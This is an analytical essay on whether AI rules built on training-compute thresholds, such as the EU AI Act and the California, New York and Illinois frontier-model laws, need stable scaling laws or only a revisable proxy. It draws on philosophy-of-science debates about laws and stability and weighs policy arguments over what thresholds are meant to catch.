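# Do compute-based AI rules need stable scaling laws, or only a proxy that can be revised?

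## What a compute threshold is and what it assumes about scaling

A compute threshold is an amount of computation above which a legal rule applies to an AI model or the company that develops it. The amount is measured as training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The United States federal government adopted the first such rule in October 2023. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois followed, and President Trump has since revoked the federal rule.

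Legislators turned to compute as a proxy for the chance that a model contributes to large-scale harm, which is very hard to measure before the model exists. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can estimate compute before training starts and that a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's secrets. Using more compute also costs more, so a threshold spares university groups and small firms. The proxy relies on the assumption that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that a more capable model may be more dangerous.

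### Counting the operations

The usual unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. It is easily confused with FLOP/s, the number of these operations a chip performs each second. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled and FLOP/s to its speed. Heim and Koessler give the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion operations a second and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at that speed. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, so reaching it in a week would take about 53,000 of these chips at full rated speed. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports that chips typically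 achieve only 20 to 60 percent of their rated speed when training language models, so in practice it would take between 90,000 and 265,000 chips.

That calculation (chips, times rated speed, times duration, times the share of the rating achieved) is one of two standard ways to estimate training compute. The other starts from the model. A language model consists of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and it learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token the computer first runs the model forward to get a prediction, at a cost of about two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which costs about four more. With N parameters and D tokens, the total is

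C = 6ND

N counts only the active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. This matters for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 percent below the detailed count of 4.06 × 10^25. The detailed count includes attention, the step that relates each token to the others in its text and takes more compute as texts get longer. Both figures are above the EU threshold and below the American ones.

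Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that their results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. This hardly matters for most models, since the legal thresholds are a factor of ten apart and the compute used in the largest training runs has been growing four- or fivefold a year. But for a model close to a threshold, the difference could determine whether the law applies.

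It is harder to decide which operations to count. Most of the compute has historically gone into pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then fine-tune the model on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, because fine-tuning usually added around 1 percent. A year later Erben and colleagues put the later phases at about 20 percent for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which they admitted they would not have expected a year before. The EU's legislators chose a wide definition. *Recital 111* (AI Act Service Desk), which explains the threshold, includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, which is training text produced by other models. Erben and colleagues would leave out most synthetic data because a developer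 can reuse it for any number of models. The compute used as the proxy therefore has no settled definition yet, though a model far above or below the threshold will fall on the same side under any of these definitions.

### From compute to risk

People usually cite scaling laws as the evidence for compute thresholds. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its compute, size or training data. If a developer trains the same kind of model with more compute, and divides the extra sensibly between a larger model and more text, the loss falls along a smooth, predictable curve.

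A scaling law relates compute to loss, which measures a model's error in predicting text. Legislators use compute thresholds to address harm, so a threshold works only if compute tracks loss, loss tracks capability, and capability tracks risk.

Compute tracks loss well. Erben and colleagues reproduce data on 231 language models, collected by the research group Epoch AI, in which larger training runs clearly go with lower loss. Heim and Koessler note that the direct relation holds for a given model architecture and training algorithm. Developers keep improving both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites estimates that better algorithms improve language models as much every nine months as doubling compute would. At any one date, a model with ten times the compute will very probably have the lower loss, but the same number of operations produces a better model each year.

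Compute is less closely related to capability, meaning the ability to complete actual tasks. According to Erben and colleagues, compute correlates only weakly with overall performance across many tasks, though well enough to forecast scores on existing benchmarks, and does not reliably predict performance on any single task. This is a problem for regulators, who often worry about specific abilities, such as breaking into a secure network or helping a novice make a pathogen. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on arithmetic, and then performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying ability improves gradually. They may be right, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds* argues that all-or-nothing success is often what matters, as with getting a sum right or keeping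 a car from crashing, and for legal purposes this argument seems sound.

Training after the first phase further weakens the relation between training compute and capability. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose accuracy on a school mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent with about 2 percent more compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such techniques can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Some gains also come from inference compute, the computation a model uses when answering, which a training threshold does not count. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including more inference compute, though more compute in initial training continues to help.

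How much risk a model's capabilities create depends on the world outside the model. Heim and Koessler give two reasons to expect risk to rise with capability. Many abilities, most obviously automated hacking, are useful to attackers as well as ordinary users. More capable models also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so a failure does more damage. But people adapt, and Erben and colleagues note that a model that was dangerous at release may stop being dangerous once defenders have comparable tools. They call the relation between capabilities and systemic risk "poorly understood". A narrow model trained with little compute can also be hazardous in its own field. Heim and Koessler favour thresholds, but they describe compute as a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk.

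A compute threshold could fail even if a scaling law held perfectly, because the law describes only how loss changes with compute.

### The thresholds and what they trigger

The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. The order is no longer in force, but Illinois's threshold mirrors its figure, as the law firm McDermott notes in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. The Californian, New York and Illinois texts share a core definition of a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a general model that developers can adapt to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The definition appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which reproduces the Californian act; the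 amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed for the RAISE Act; and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that the state senate engrossed.

New York's legislature first paired the compute figure with a test of $100 million in computing costs, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Hochul then secured amendments that aligned the RAISE Act with California's act, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The same firm covers California's act in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), and Wilson Sonsini (2026) covers the Illinois one.

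The European threshold is ten times lower. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the consolidated law as of 27 July 2026, still sets it at 10^25.

| Rule | Threshold | Adopted | Status in December 2026 | Source for dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | 30 October 2023 | Revoked in January 2025 | *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* |
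| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | June 2024 | In force; duties for these models apply since 2 August 2025 | *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*; Erben and colleagues |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 29 September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 | AGORA; Davis Wright Tremaine |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | December 2025; amended 27 March 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Davis Wright Tremaine |
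| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 operations | 6 July 2026 | Most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 | Wilson Sonsini; Illinois General Assembly |

In the EU, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Its provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model meets or will meet the threshold. The provider must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It may try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model's capabilities pose no systemic risk, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission also uses a lower threshold,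 10^23 FLOP, in deciding whether a model counts as general-purpose. That classification alone brings lighter duties, such as compliance with copyright law.

The three states place duties on developers, based first on compute and then on revenue. Any company that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish a short transparency report when it releases the model. It must also report critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Companies that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, comply with it, and summarise their risk assessments. Illinois adds a yearly independent audit. The federal order, while in force, required companies to notify the government of training runs above the compute threshold, report how they protected the finished model from theft,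 and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

None of these rules bans a model for its size. Illinois comes closest. From 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, but it can meet this condition by filing the statement and paying a fee. The European rules go beyond filing and require providers to mitigate risks, but the number of operations does not determine which mitigations they must adopt. Heim and Koessler call compute an "initial filter" because it is used to identify models that deserve a closer look, and any further requirements depend on what that closer look finds.

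A filter can tolerate mistakes that a ban could not. If a harmless model lands above the threshold, its developer has to complete some evaluations and reports. A dangerous model below the threshold is the more serious mistake, and the laws handle it differently. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its compute. The state definitions don't allow this, and California's legislature conceded in its findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and call for further legislation. The state laws therefore depend more on the threshold than the European law does, even though they require less of the companies above it.

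A fixed threshold will also not cover the same sort of group for long. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 operations in July 2026, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold that covers more than 200 models is a different policy from one that covers a handful, even if the wording of the law is the same.

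Recital 111 of the AI Act calls compute "one of the relevant approximations" for capability and treats the threshold as an initial one, which the Commission should adjust as technology changes. But it also expects thresholds to be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risks. A strict reading of that phrase requires a given number of operations to indicate much the same capability and danger in any year, whoever trained the model and by whatever method. A looser reading requires only that compute sort models roughly correctly until the threshold is revised. In that case, how quickly the relation between compute and risk changes, and how quickly the threshold can be updated, matter more than the form of the scaling curve.

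## Conceptual analysis: how stable a regularity must be before people can rely on it

The strict reading of "strong predictors" requires something close to a law of nature, and philosophers of science disagree about how many such laws exist outside physics, or even within it. Their debate is relevant to compute thresholds because much of it concerns what people can do with a regularity that has exceptions or may not last. It also provides a way to describe how stable a regularity is, in terms of how much the world would have to change before the regularity stopped holding.

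### The traditional standard

Mitchell (2000), in *Dimensions of Scientific Law*, lists four conditions that philosophers have traditionally set for a scientific law. It must have empirical content, so that it isn't true by logic or definition alone. It must be universal, covering all of space and time, and it must be true without exception. It must also hold by natural necessity rather than by accident.

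Natural necessity is the hardest of these to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Laws of Nature* repeats the usual illustration, a pair of true statements: no sphere of gold is a mile across, and no sphere of uranium is a mile across. Nobody thinks the gold statement is a law, since it holds only because so much gold never came together in one place. The uranium statement plausibly is one, because that much uranium would explode first. Philosophers often test for the difference by asking what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose all the coins in the philosopher Nelson Goodman's pocket are copper. If someone had slipped a quarter into the pocket, it would not have turned into copper, so the statement about the coins is only accidentally true.

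A relation between compute and danger that met all four conditions would be ideal for a legislator because it would hold for every model that anyone will ever train, by any method. A threshold mostly applies to models that do not exist when the legislature votes, so the legislature has to assume that a pattern found in the models it knows about will hold for later ones.

But very few regularities meet the four conditions. In the 1990s the philosopher John Beatty argued that none in biology do. As Woodward (2001) summarises it in *Law and Explanation in Biology*, Beatty's thesis is that any generalization about living things either belongs to mathematics, physics or chemistry, or describes a contingent outcome of evolution. His main example was Mendel's law of segregation. Sexually reproducing organisms carry their genes in pairs, and under Mendel's law half of an organism's sex cells receive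 one member of a given pair and half receive the other. The law has exceptions, because some genes end up in more than half of the sex cells, which biologists call meiotic drive. And the 50:50 pattern is common only because natural selection happened to favour it.

In *Pragmatic Laws*, Mitchell (1997) distinguishes two claims in Beatty's argument. The first, which Beatty called weak contingency, is that the conditions that make a biological rule true may disappear. The second, strong contingency, is that the same starting conditions and selection pressures could have led to a different outcome that worked equally well. Beatty concluded that nothing in nature necessitates such rules, so they are not laws. By the same reasoning, the relation between training compute and capability would not be a law either, because it depends on training methods that engineers devised and can replace.

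### Mitchell's reply

Mitchell accepts Beatty's biology but rejects his conclusion. She begins with three ways to decide whether a generalization is a law. One could check it against a definition, as Beatty did. One could compare it with admired examples from physics. Or one could ask what scientists use laws for and see how well the generalization serves those purposes. Mitchell takes this last approach, which she calls pragmatic. Scientists use laws to predict events, to explain them and to intervene successfully, and a generalization works as a law to the extent that it supports these activities.

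She then argues that contingency does not separate biology from physics. Galileo's law of free fall, under which bodies near the ground accelerate at 9.8 metres per second squared, depends on the mass of the Earth. Fourier's law of heat conduction applies only because the universe has not settled to a uniform temperature. These conditions could have been different, as could the history of sexual reproduction, but some would take more to change than others.

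So Mitchell replaces the two boxes, law and accident, with a continuum. Five of her examples, from most to least stable, run as follows.

| Regularity | What it depends on | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of mass-energy | Extremely stable features of the universe | Nothing known; perhaps conditions near a black hole |
| Conservation of mass | Energies too low to turn matter into energy | Nuclear reactions |
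| Galileo's law of free fall | The mass of the Earth | A different mass |
| Mendel's 50:50 segregation | Evolutionary conditions that favour an even split | The spread of a gene with meiotic drive |
| All the coins in Goodman's pocket are copper | What Goodman has put there | One quarter |

Before the twentieth century, scientists would have said that conservation of mass had no exceptions. They now know that it fails at high energies, but they still use it every day because they know roughly where it fails. Mitchell concludes that a law with exceptions can still be useful as long as people have some understanding of where it applies.

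People need more information to rely on a less stable regularity. Anyone could apply a perfectly universal law anywhere without checking, but the user of a less stable regularity has to know under what conditions it held before and find out whether those conditions still hold. The less stable the conditions, the more the user has to check.

The chapter *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models* reaches a similar view from the same biological examples, and treats "law or accident?" as the wrong question. Whether to call a regularity in the middle of the range a "law" is mostly a choice of words. The same is true of scaling laws, so a legislator cannot infer from researchers' use of the word how long the relation will last.

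### Stability, strength and abstraction

Mitchell distinguishes stability from strength and abstraction. Strength is how reliably the outcome follows when the conditions hold. The second law of thermodynamics depends on very stable conditions, but it is probabilistic. Entropy could fall through the chance movement of molecules, though this is so unlikely that engineers can ignore it. Mendel's law is also probabilistic, and it predicts the makeup of a thousand sex cells much better than that of any single cell.

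Abstraction is how much detail a generalization leaves out, and the right amount depends on the purpose. An oceanographer studying tides can treat all water as the same substance, but a chemist using nuclear magnetic resonance cannot, because the measurement depends on whether a molecule contains ordinary hydrogen or deuterium, its heavier form.

These distinctions separate complaints about compute thresholds that people often confuse. Erben, Negele and colleagues report that compute correlates only weakly with performance across many tasks, which is a problem of strength. Better algorithms create a problem of stability, because they let developers build an equally capable model with less compute each year. Revising the threshold helps only with stability. A regulator can update it every year to track a changing relation, but if models with equal compute in the same year differ greatly in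 how dangerous they are, no threshold will sort them well. The regulator would need an additional measure, such as a capability test. A count of operations is also highly abstract, since it ignores the data, the architecture and the model's purpose. That may be acceptable for a first filter, but not for judging whether a particular model could help someone make a pathogen.

One of the biological regularities that Mitchell mentions is itself a scaling law. Kleiber's law relates an animal's metabolic rate R, the rate at which it uses energy, to its body mass M:

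R = cM^(3/4)

An animal 10,000 times heavier than another uses energy about 1,000 times as fast. According to *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models*, biologists found this scaling pattern in the 1930s but could not explain it for decades. In 1997, researchers derived it from general features of the networks that carry substances around the body, such as blood vessels, assuming these networks are as efficient as possible. Evolution does not always produce efficient designs, so the law still depends on evolutionary history even though it can be derived.

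The exponent of 3/4 is the same across groups of animals, but the constant c differs a little from group to group. The exponent is enough to compare the metabolic rates of a large and a small animal in the same group, but calculating an actual metabolic rate from body mass also requires c. A compute threshold likewise depends on the constant, because it uses an amount of compute to stand for a level of capability. If better algorithms change the constant, a given number of operations will correspond to a different level of capability even if the slope of the curve stays the same. Training experiments supply most of the evidence that the slope is stable, but a fixed threshold also requires evidence that the constant is stable.

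### The case for a difference in kind

Lange (1999), in *Laws, Counterfactuals, Stability, and Degrees of Lawhood*, argues that laws and accidents differ in kind rather than lying on one scale. Lange shows that the natural reason for placing them on one scale, that a law would survive a wider range of changes than an accident would, is wrong as it stands.

An accidental regularity can survive changes that a law of nature would not. Suppose that all the wires on a table happen to be copper. If copper had been an electrical insulator, the law that copper conducts electricity would have been false, but the wires on the table would still have been copper. Or suppose that President Clinton keeps only dimes in a certain pocket. He would refuse to put a quarter there, though he might make an exception for an enormous campaign cheque. If a body on Jupiter had accelerated last year with no net force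 acting on it, Newton's first law of motion would have been false, but Clinton would still have refused the quarter.

Lange distinguishes laws from accidents by looking at whole sets of truths. He calls a set stable if all its members would still have been true under any supposition that is logically consistent with all of them. The laws of nature, taken together, are stable in this sense. Adding an accident, such as the fact that the matches in a certain matchbook are never lit, makes the set unstable. The enlarged set is consistent with someone striking one of the matches, but because the matches are dry and there is oxygen in the room, a struck match would have lit, and a member of the set would have been false. Lange argues that the same happens with any accident one adds, except in the trivial case where the set contains every truth. He allows that there may be several grades of necessity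 among the laws themselves, but rejects a scale that runs from the laws down to accidental facts about the coins in someone's pocket.

The examples do show that regularities can't be ranked by the range of changes they survive. They weaken Mitchell's practical point much less, because Lange is explaining what makes a law a law, and people often have good reason to rely on accidental regularities. Lange gives the example of a tree whose fifty pears are all ripe. That is not a law, but if there had been another pear on the tree, it would have been ripe too, since all the pears have had much the same weather. If the spring had been cooler, they might not be ripe now.

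How the pears differ from Goodman's coins matters more to a regulator than how they differ from Newton's laws. The fifty pears are a good guide to the next pear because something they share explains why they are ripe, whereas the coins in the pocket are no guide to the next coin. Similarly, a compute threshold can work if whatever has kept the models below it from being dangerous will also apply to the next model of that size. The date matters too, because pears that are ripe this week will not be in the same state next month.

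### Acting on weak and temporary regularities

Leuridan (2010), in *Can Mechanisms Really Replace Laws of Nature?*, defends Mitchell against the objection that if weak and short-lived regularities count, almost anything does. He uses cases from preventive medicine, taken from a 1965 article by Austin Bradford Hill. In the London cholera epidemic of 1854, John Snow counted 71 deaths per 10,000 houses among those that got sewage-polluted water from one company, and 5 per 10,000 among those that got sewage-free water from a rival. The relation was weak, since more than 99 percent of the houses with polluted water had no deaths. But their death rate was fourteen times as high, which was ample reason to act.

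Hill's other case concerns stability. Arsenic can cause skin cancer in humans, but when Hill wrote his article, nobody had shown the same effect in any other animal. People who wanted to protect workers could still rely on the regularity, even though it was confined to one species.

Using compute as a filter resembles the cholera case. The filter can be worthwhile even if most models above the threshold are harmless, as long as risk is concentrated there. But the weaker the relation between compute and risk, the harder it is to justify anything more burdensome than a closer look at those models.

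Woodward, like Mitchell, rejects a strict division between laws and accidents, but he thinks stability is the wrong thing to measure. He asks whether a relation is invariant, meaning whether it would continue to hold if someone intervened to change one of the things it relates. A barometer's needle dependably drops before a storm because low air pressure causes both, but pushing the needle down by hand does not bring on a storm. Woodward's own example is the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, which has a temperature of 2.7 degrees above absolute zero in every region of space. Few patterns are more stable, but warming one region would not change the temperature of the others.

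A relation can also be invariant without being widespread. By Hooke's law, a spring pulls back with a force proportional to how far someone has stretched it:

F = −kX

Here X is the extension and k is a constant for that type of spring. The formula might hold only for one unusual type of spring and only between two lengths, and it fails if someone stretches the spring too far or overheats it. Within those limits, a person can choose any extension and predict the force. Woodward therefore treats invariance as a matter of degree, with a minimum. Some relations are invariant under many interventions and some under few, but those invariant under none, such as the statement about the coins, give no information about what an intervention would do.

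A compute threshold may not need invariance. A regulator uses it to pick out models for scrutiny, not to change a model's danger by changing its compute. Leuridan notes that policy may rest on relations that are not causal, and distinguishes policies that manipulate something from policies that select. A doctor can use a symptom to choose whom to test without assuming that the symptom causes the disease.

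However, this holds only while nobody changes the symptom to avoid the test. Developers decide how much compute to use, and a threshold gives them a reason to use less. Increasing compute does lower a model's loss if everything else stays the same, so the relation survives that intervention. But the regulator needs to infer low capability from low compute, and this inference fails if a developer cuts training compute and makes up the difference with better algorithms or more inference compute. A threshold therefore works only if the correlation between compute and capability survives the incentive the rule creates. That incentive is probably modest when the duty is to file a report, and would be much larger if crossing the threshold meant a ban.

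Other conditions rarely stay the same outside a laboratory, which is Nancy Cartwright's longstanding criticism of laws in general. As Mitchell describes her position, even the laws of physics are true only with other things equal, and describe at best the shielded arrangements that scientists construct with great effort. Cartwright concludes that science can do without laws, while Mitchell prefers to keep the word and loosen its meaning, but Cartwright's observation matters here whoever is right about the word. Researchers who fit a scaling law to their own training runs build a shielded arrangement by keeping the architecture and training algorithm fixed and varying the compute. A legal threshold applies outside such arrangements, to competing companies that constantly change their methods. A scaling law can therefore fit the experiment very closely and still perform poorly as a legal proxy.

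### Whether a proxy still needs a regularity

On the looser reading of "strong predictors", the proxy only has to work until the next revision. A good objection is that trusting a proxy for two years means assuming that the relation between compute and capability will not change too much in that time. That limit on the rate of change is itself a regularity, so there would then be no real difference between needing a law and needing only a proxy.

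The debate about biology contains a close parallel. Elliott Sober disputes Beatty's reasoning in *Two Outbreaks of Lawlessness in Recent Philosophy of Biology*. By Mitchell's account, he takes a contingent rule, "if P then Q", together with the historical conditions I that made it true, and combines them into a longer statement:

I → (if P then Q)

Sober argues that this longer statement is not contingent on evolution, so there is a genuine law behind every contingent rule. Mitchell accepts the logic but objects that the letter I hides everything of interest. For Fourier's law, I is a condition that was settled in the first minutes of the universe and is very unlikely to change. For Mendel's law, I is a long and unstable list of evolutionary circumstances, and a small difference in any of them might have led to a different result. Although the two formulas look alike, someone relying on them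 would need to know very different things.

The objection about proxies can be put in similar terms. Let K(t) be the training compute that a developer needs at time t to reach some worrying level of capability. On the strict reading of "strong predictors", K is constant. A defender of revisable thresholds needs only this:

K(t + T) ≥ K(t)/m

T is the time until the next revision takes effect, and m is the factor by which K can fall before the threshold misses too many of the models it was meant to catch. The objection is correct that this inequality expresses a regularity. Any rule about future models depends on one, because it would have no basis if nothing about past models carried over to future ones.

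But the inequality is a much weaker requirement than a constant K, because K can change a good deal and still satisfy it. If the threshold is revised every year and m is 4, the compute needed could fall by half in one year and by three quarters in the next, and the threshold would remain serviceable. Nobody has to know what formula the decline follows, or whether it follows one. The inequality limits only falls in K, since a rise would make the threshold cover models that pose no concern, which is wasteful but not dangerous. It also has to hold only for the time T. So the contrast between a law and a proxy survives the objection, but as a difference of degree, since the proxy needs considerably less stability.

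The weaker assumption could still fail, because a limit on the pace of improvement depends on conditions such as research budgets, the supply of chips and the absence of a sudden breakthrough. These conditions look less stable, more like those behind Mendel's law than those behind Fourier's. Even if the limit had held for a few years, one new training method could break it within months. On Mitchell's account, the way to compensate for unstable conditions is to keep gathering information about them.

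Defenders of proxies also rely on a second regularity, that institutions will revise the threshold within the time T. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every year, it falls by a factor of 2 during a one-year wait and by a factor of 16 during a four-year wait. A threshold could therefore fail because the legislature revised it too late, even if AI progressed exactly as the threshold's designers expected.

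### A standard for relying on a regularity

Mitchell's account of how scientists use generalizations suggests a usable standard. People can base a rule on a regularity if it holds over a stated domain, for a stated period, with known signs of failure. Applying her account to legal thresholds goes beyond what she claims in these papers. Leuridan's discussion of preventive medicine comes closer, but he does not discuss legal thresholds either.

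Scientists already work in roughly this way. In *Every View is a View From Somewhere*, a recent defence of Mitchell, Andersen argues that the statement of a law should include the conditions under which to expect it to hold, and potentially the factors that would prevent it from holding. Mitchell's example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. It applies when the energy of interaction between molecules is negligible compared with their energy of motion, and it stops applying when there are very few molecules. These conditions aren't in the equation, but anyone who uses it needs to know them.

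For a compute threshold, the domain might be general-purpose models trained with broadly current methods. This would exclude specialised biological models, which would need a separate rule. The period would run until the next revision takes effect, and the regulator would state how much change it expects in that time. Others can check and dispute a figure such as "no more than fourfold a year" more easily than a general assurance that the law will keep up with technology.

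Several developments would suggest that the proxy is failing. A model well below the threshold might match models above it on the tasks that worry the regulator. The compute needed to reach a fixed score on those tasks might fall faster than the regulator assumed. Developers might move much of their spending from training to inference. Each of these can be measured, but only if somebody tests models below the threshold as well as above it. A regulator that collects information only from developers above the threshold will learn little about cases where the proxy has failed.

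It also matters when an exception is discovered. *Laws, Mechanisms, and Models* describes how the claim that all spiders are carnivorous was used in teaching as an example of a biological pattern with no exceptions, until researchers found a vegetarian spider. That mistake did no harm and could be corrected after the discovery. If a dangerous model falls below the compute threshold, the first clear exception might be the harm that the rule was supposed to prevent, so a useful sign of failure must be detectable by testers before the model is released.

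## Policy arguments: what different thresholds ask of the link between compute and capability

K(t) is the compute a developer needs to reach some worrying capability, so how fast it falls matters most to a legislature that wants to catch every model with that capability. But a legislature may instead want to single out the most advanced AI systems, a goal that *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* reports government and industry mostly agree on. "Most advanced" could mean better than a fixed standard, or better than the other models of the day. A legislature might also care less about the model than about reaching companies that can afford serious safety testing.

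For several years one number served all these aims, so nobody had to decide which aim a threshold was for. Developers made progress mainly by scaling up pre-training, so the largest runs produced the most capable models, and only rich companies could pay for them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes how this let regulators track chips and energy to see which companies were scaling up, and roughly predict how big an advance a new model would be. Once developers find other ways to improve models, one number no longer serves every aim.

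### Three purposes

Catching every model that reaches a fixed level of capability is the most demanding aim. The regulator has to know K today, how quickly it is falling, and how much it differs between developers, because the threshold must suit the most efficient developer, not the average one. Errors in the estimated rate of decline compound over time. Suppose the regulator halves the threshold every year while K falls to a third of its previous value. After three years, the threshold is an eighth of its original value and K is a twenty-seventh, so a developer could reach the capability with less than a third of the compute that triggers the rule.

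Catching the current leaders requires only a correct ranking. Suppose a model's capability at time t is

capability = f(C, t)

where f rises with training compute C. Then the ten models with the most compute are also the ten most capable, whatever the shape of f and however much it changes from year to year. An algorithm that halved the compute needed for everything would leave the ranking alone, as long as all developers adopted it. The ranking fails when developers working at the same time get very different amounts of capability from the same compute. The regulator doesn't need a scaling law for this, but has to keep up with the size of the largest runs.

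If a threshold is meant to catch well-funded developers, compute only has to track spending, not capability. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that the compute for a training run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. The relation between compute and spending also changes as chips improve. They cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years.

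The three aims require revisions that differ greatly in size and in direction. The table shows where a threshold of 10^25 should stand after three years under each aim, if better algorithms halve K every nine months, the largest runs grow fourfold a year, and prices fall at the rate just given.

| What the threshold should catch | What compute must track | Change over three years | New threshold |
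|---|---|---|---|
| Every model at the original level of capability | Capability, at a known and steady rate | Falls 16-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 |
| The current leaders | Rank among models of the same period | Rises 64-fold | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Developers who spend as much on a run as before | Spending | Rises 2.7-fold | 2.7 × 10^25 |

The highest and lowest of these differ by a factor of about a thousand. A regulator can't say whether the 10^25 threshold has become too high or too low without choosing an aim.

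Governor Newsom requested *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have regulated models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the report, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend deciding what a threshold is for before choosing what it measures. They suggest that a legislature could use headcount or revenue to protect startups, test models for the relevant abilities if it is worried about misuse, or measure how widely people use a model if it is worried about large-scale disruption. They don't favour any one of these aims, but they conclude that legislatures should not use training compute alone.

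### Compute as a measure of capability

Sara Hooker's criticism in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) applies mainly to thresholds that represent a fixed level of danger. She treats 10^25 and 10^26 as claims that risk changes at those points, and objects that neither the American nor the European policy gave a reason for its number. Justifying one, she argues, would require predicting how risk grows with compute, which researchers do badly. Scaling laws predict loss better than practical ability, and researchers often fit them to fewer than 100 models because each data point requires an expensive training run. Some abilities scale predictably (code generation has done so over ten orders of magnitude of compute), but others are erratic, and legislators need forecasts further ahead than anyone can make reliably.

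Hooker adds that the relation between compute and capability will change even if someone measures it. On one public leaderboard, the best score among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from 39 to 77 percent in about two years. A new architecture could make any existing threshold irrelevant. She doubts that a forecast of scaling made before 2012 would have held after convolutional networks transformed image recognition that year.

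The American order's separate threshold for biological models offers a small test of Hooker's view. It was set at 10^23 operations, lower than the general threshold, and applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences such as proteins. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six, and that models at or near the threshold did not seem decidedly riskier than earlier ones. If the threshold was meant to mark where danger rises, it was probably in the wrong place. Developers could also avoid it by keeping biological data below half of the total.

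Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* turns Hooker's essay into advice for policymakers. Hooker led a research group at Cohere, which develops language models and so has a commercial interest in the answer, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest.

This is a persuasive case against using compute to mark a fixed capability, and the main defenders of compute thresholds concede most of it. Heim and Koessler consider a measure called effective compute, which corrects for better algorithms by estimating how much compute a developer using older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. A regulator who wanted to hold capability constant would need something like this. Heim and Koessler advise against using it in regulation because it has rarely been measured, researchers disagree about which performance test to use, and nobody knows the figure before training.

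Heim and Koessler think compute is good enough for an initial filter, even though it is a crude measure. They compare compute thresholds with the US Environmental Protection Agency's ecological risk assessments, which first check whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and proceed to a thorough assessment only if it does. Hooker objects that two models with equal compute count as equally risky even if only one has had safety training. That would be a serious flaw if compute alone determined how the law treats a model. It matters less if compute only determines which models to examine, because both models would be examined and the examination should reveal the difference.

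Heim and Koessler are more convincing than Hooker about models above the threshold. Their filter argument is much weaker for dangerous models below it, which nobody is obliged to examine. For those models, they rely on a forecast that the relation between compute and risk will change gradually, leaving time for updates. Hooker thinks it could change radically with the next architecture. Experts' views on the role of thresholds can't settle this empirical disagreement.

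### Compute as a way to find the leaders

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends a different use of compute, which is to find the most advanced models so that regulators can watch them. It argues that dangerous abilities will probably appear first in those models. The leading language models have consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, although smaller models sometimes beat larger ones.

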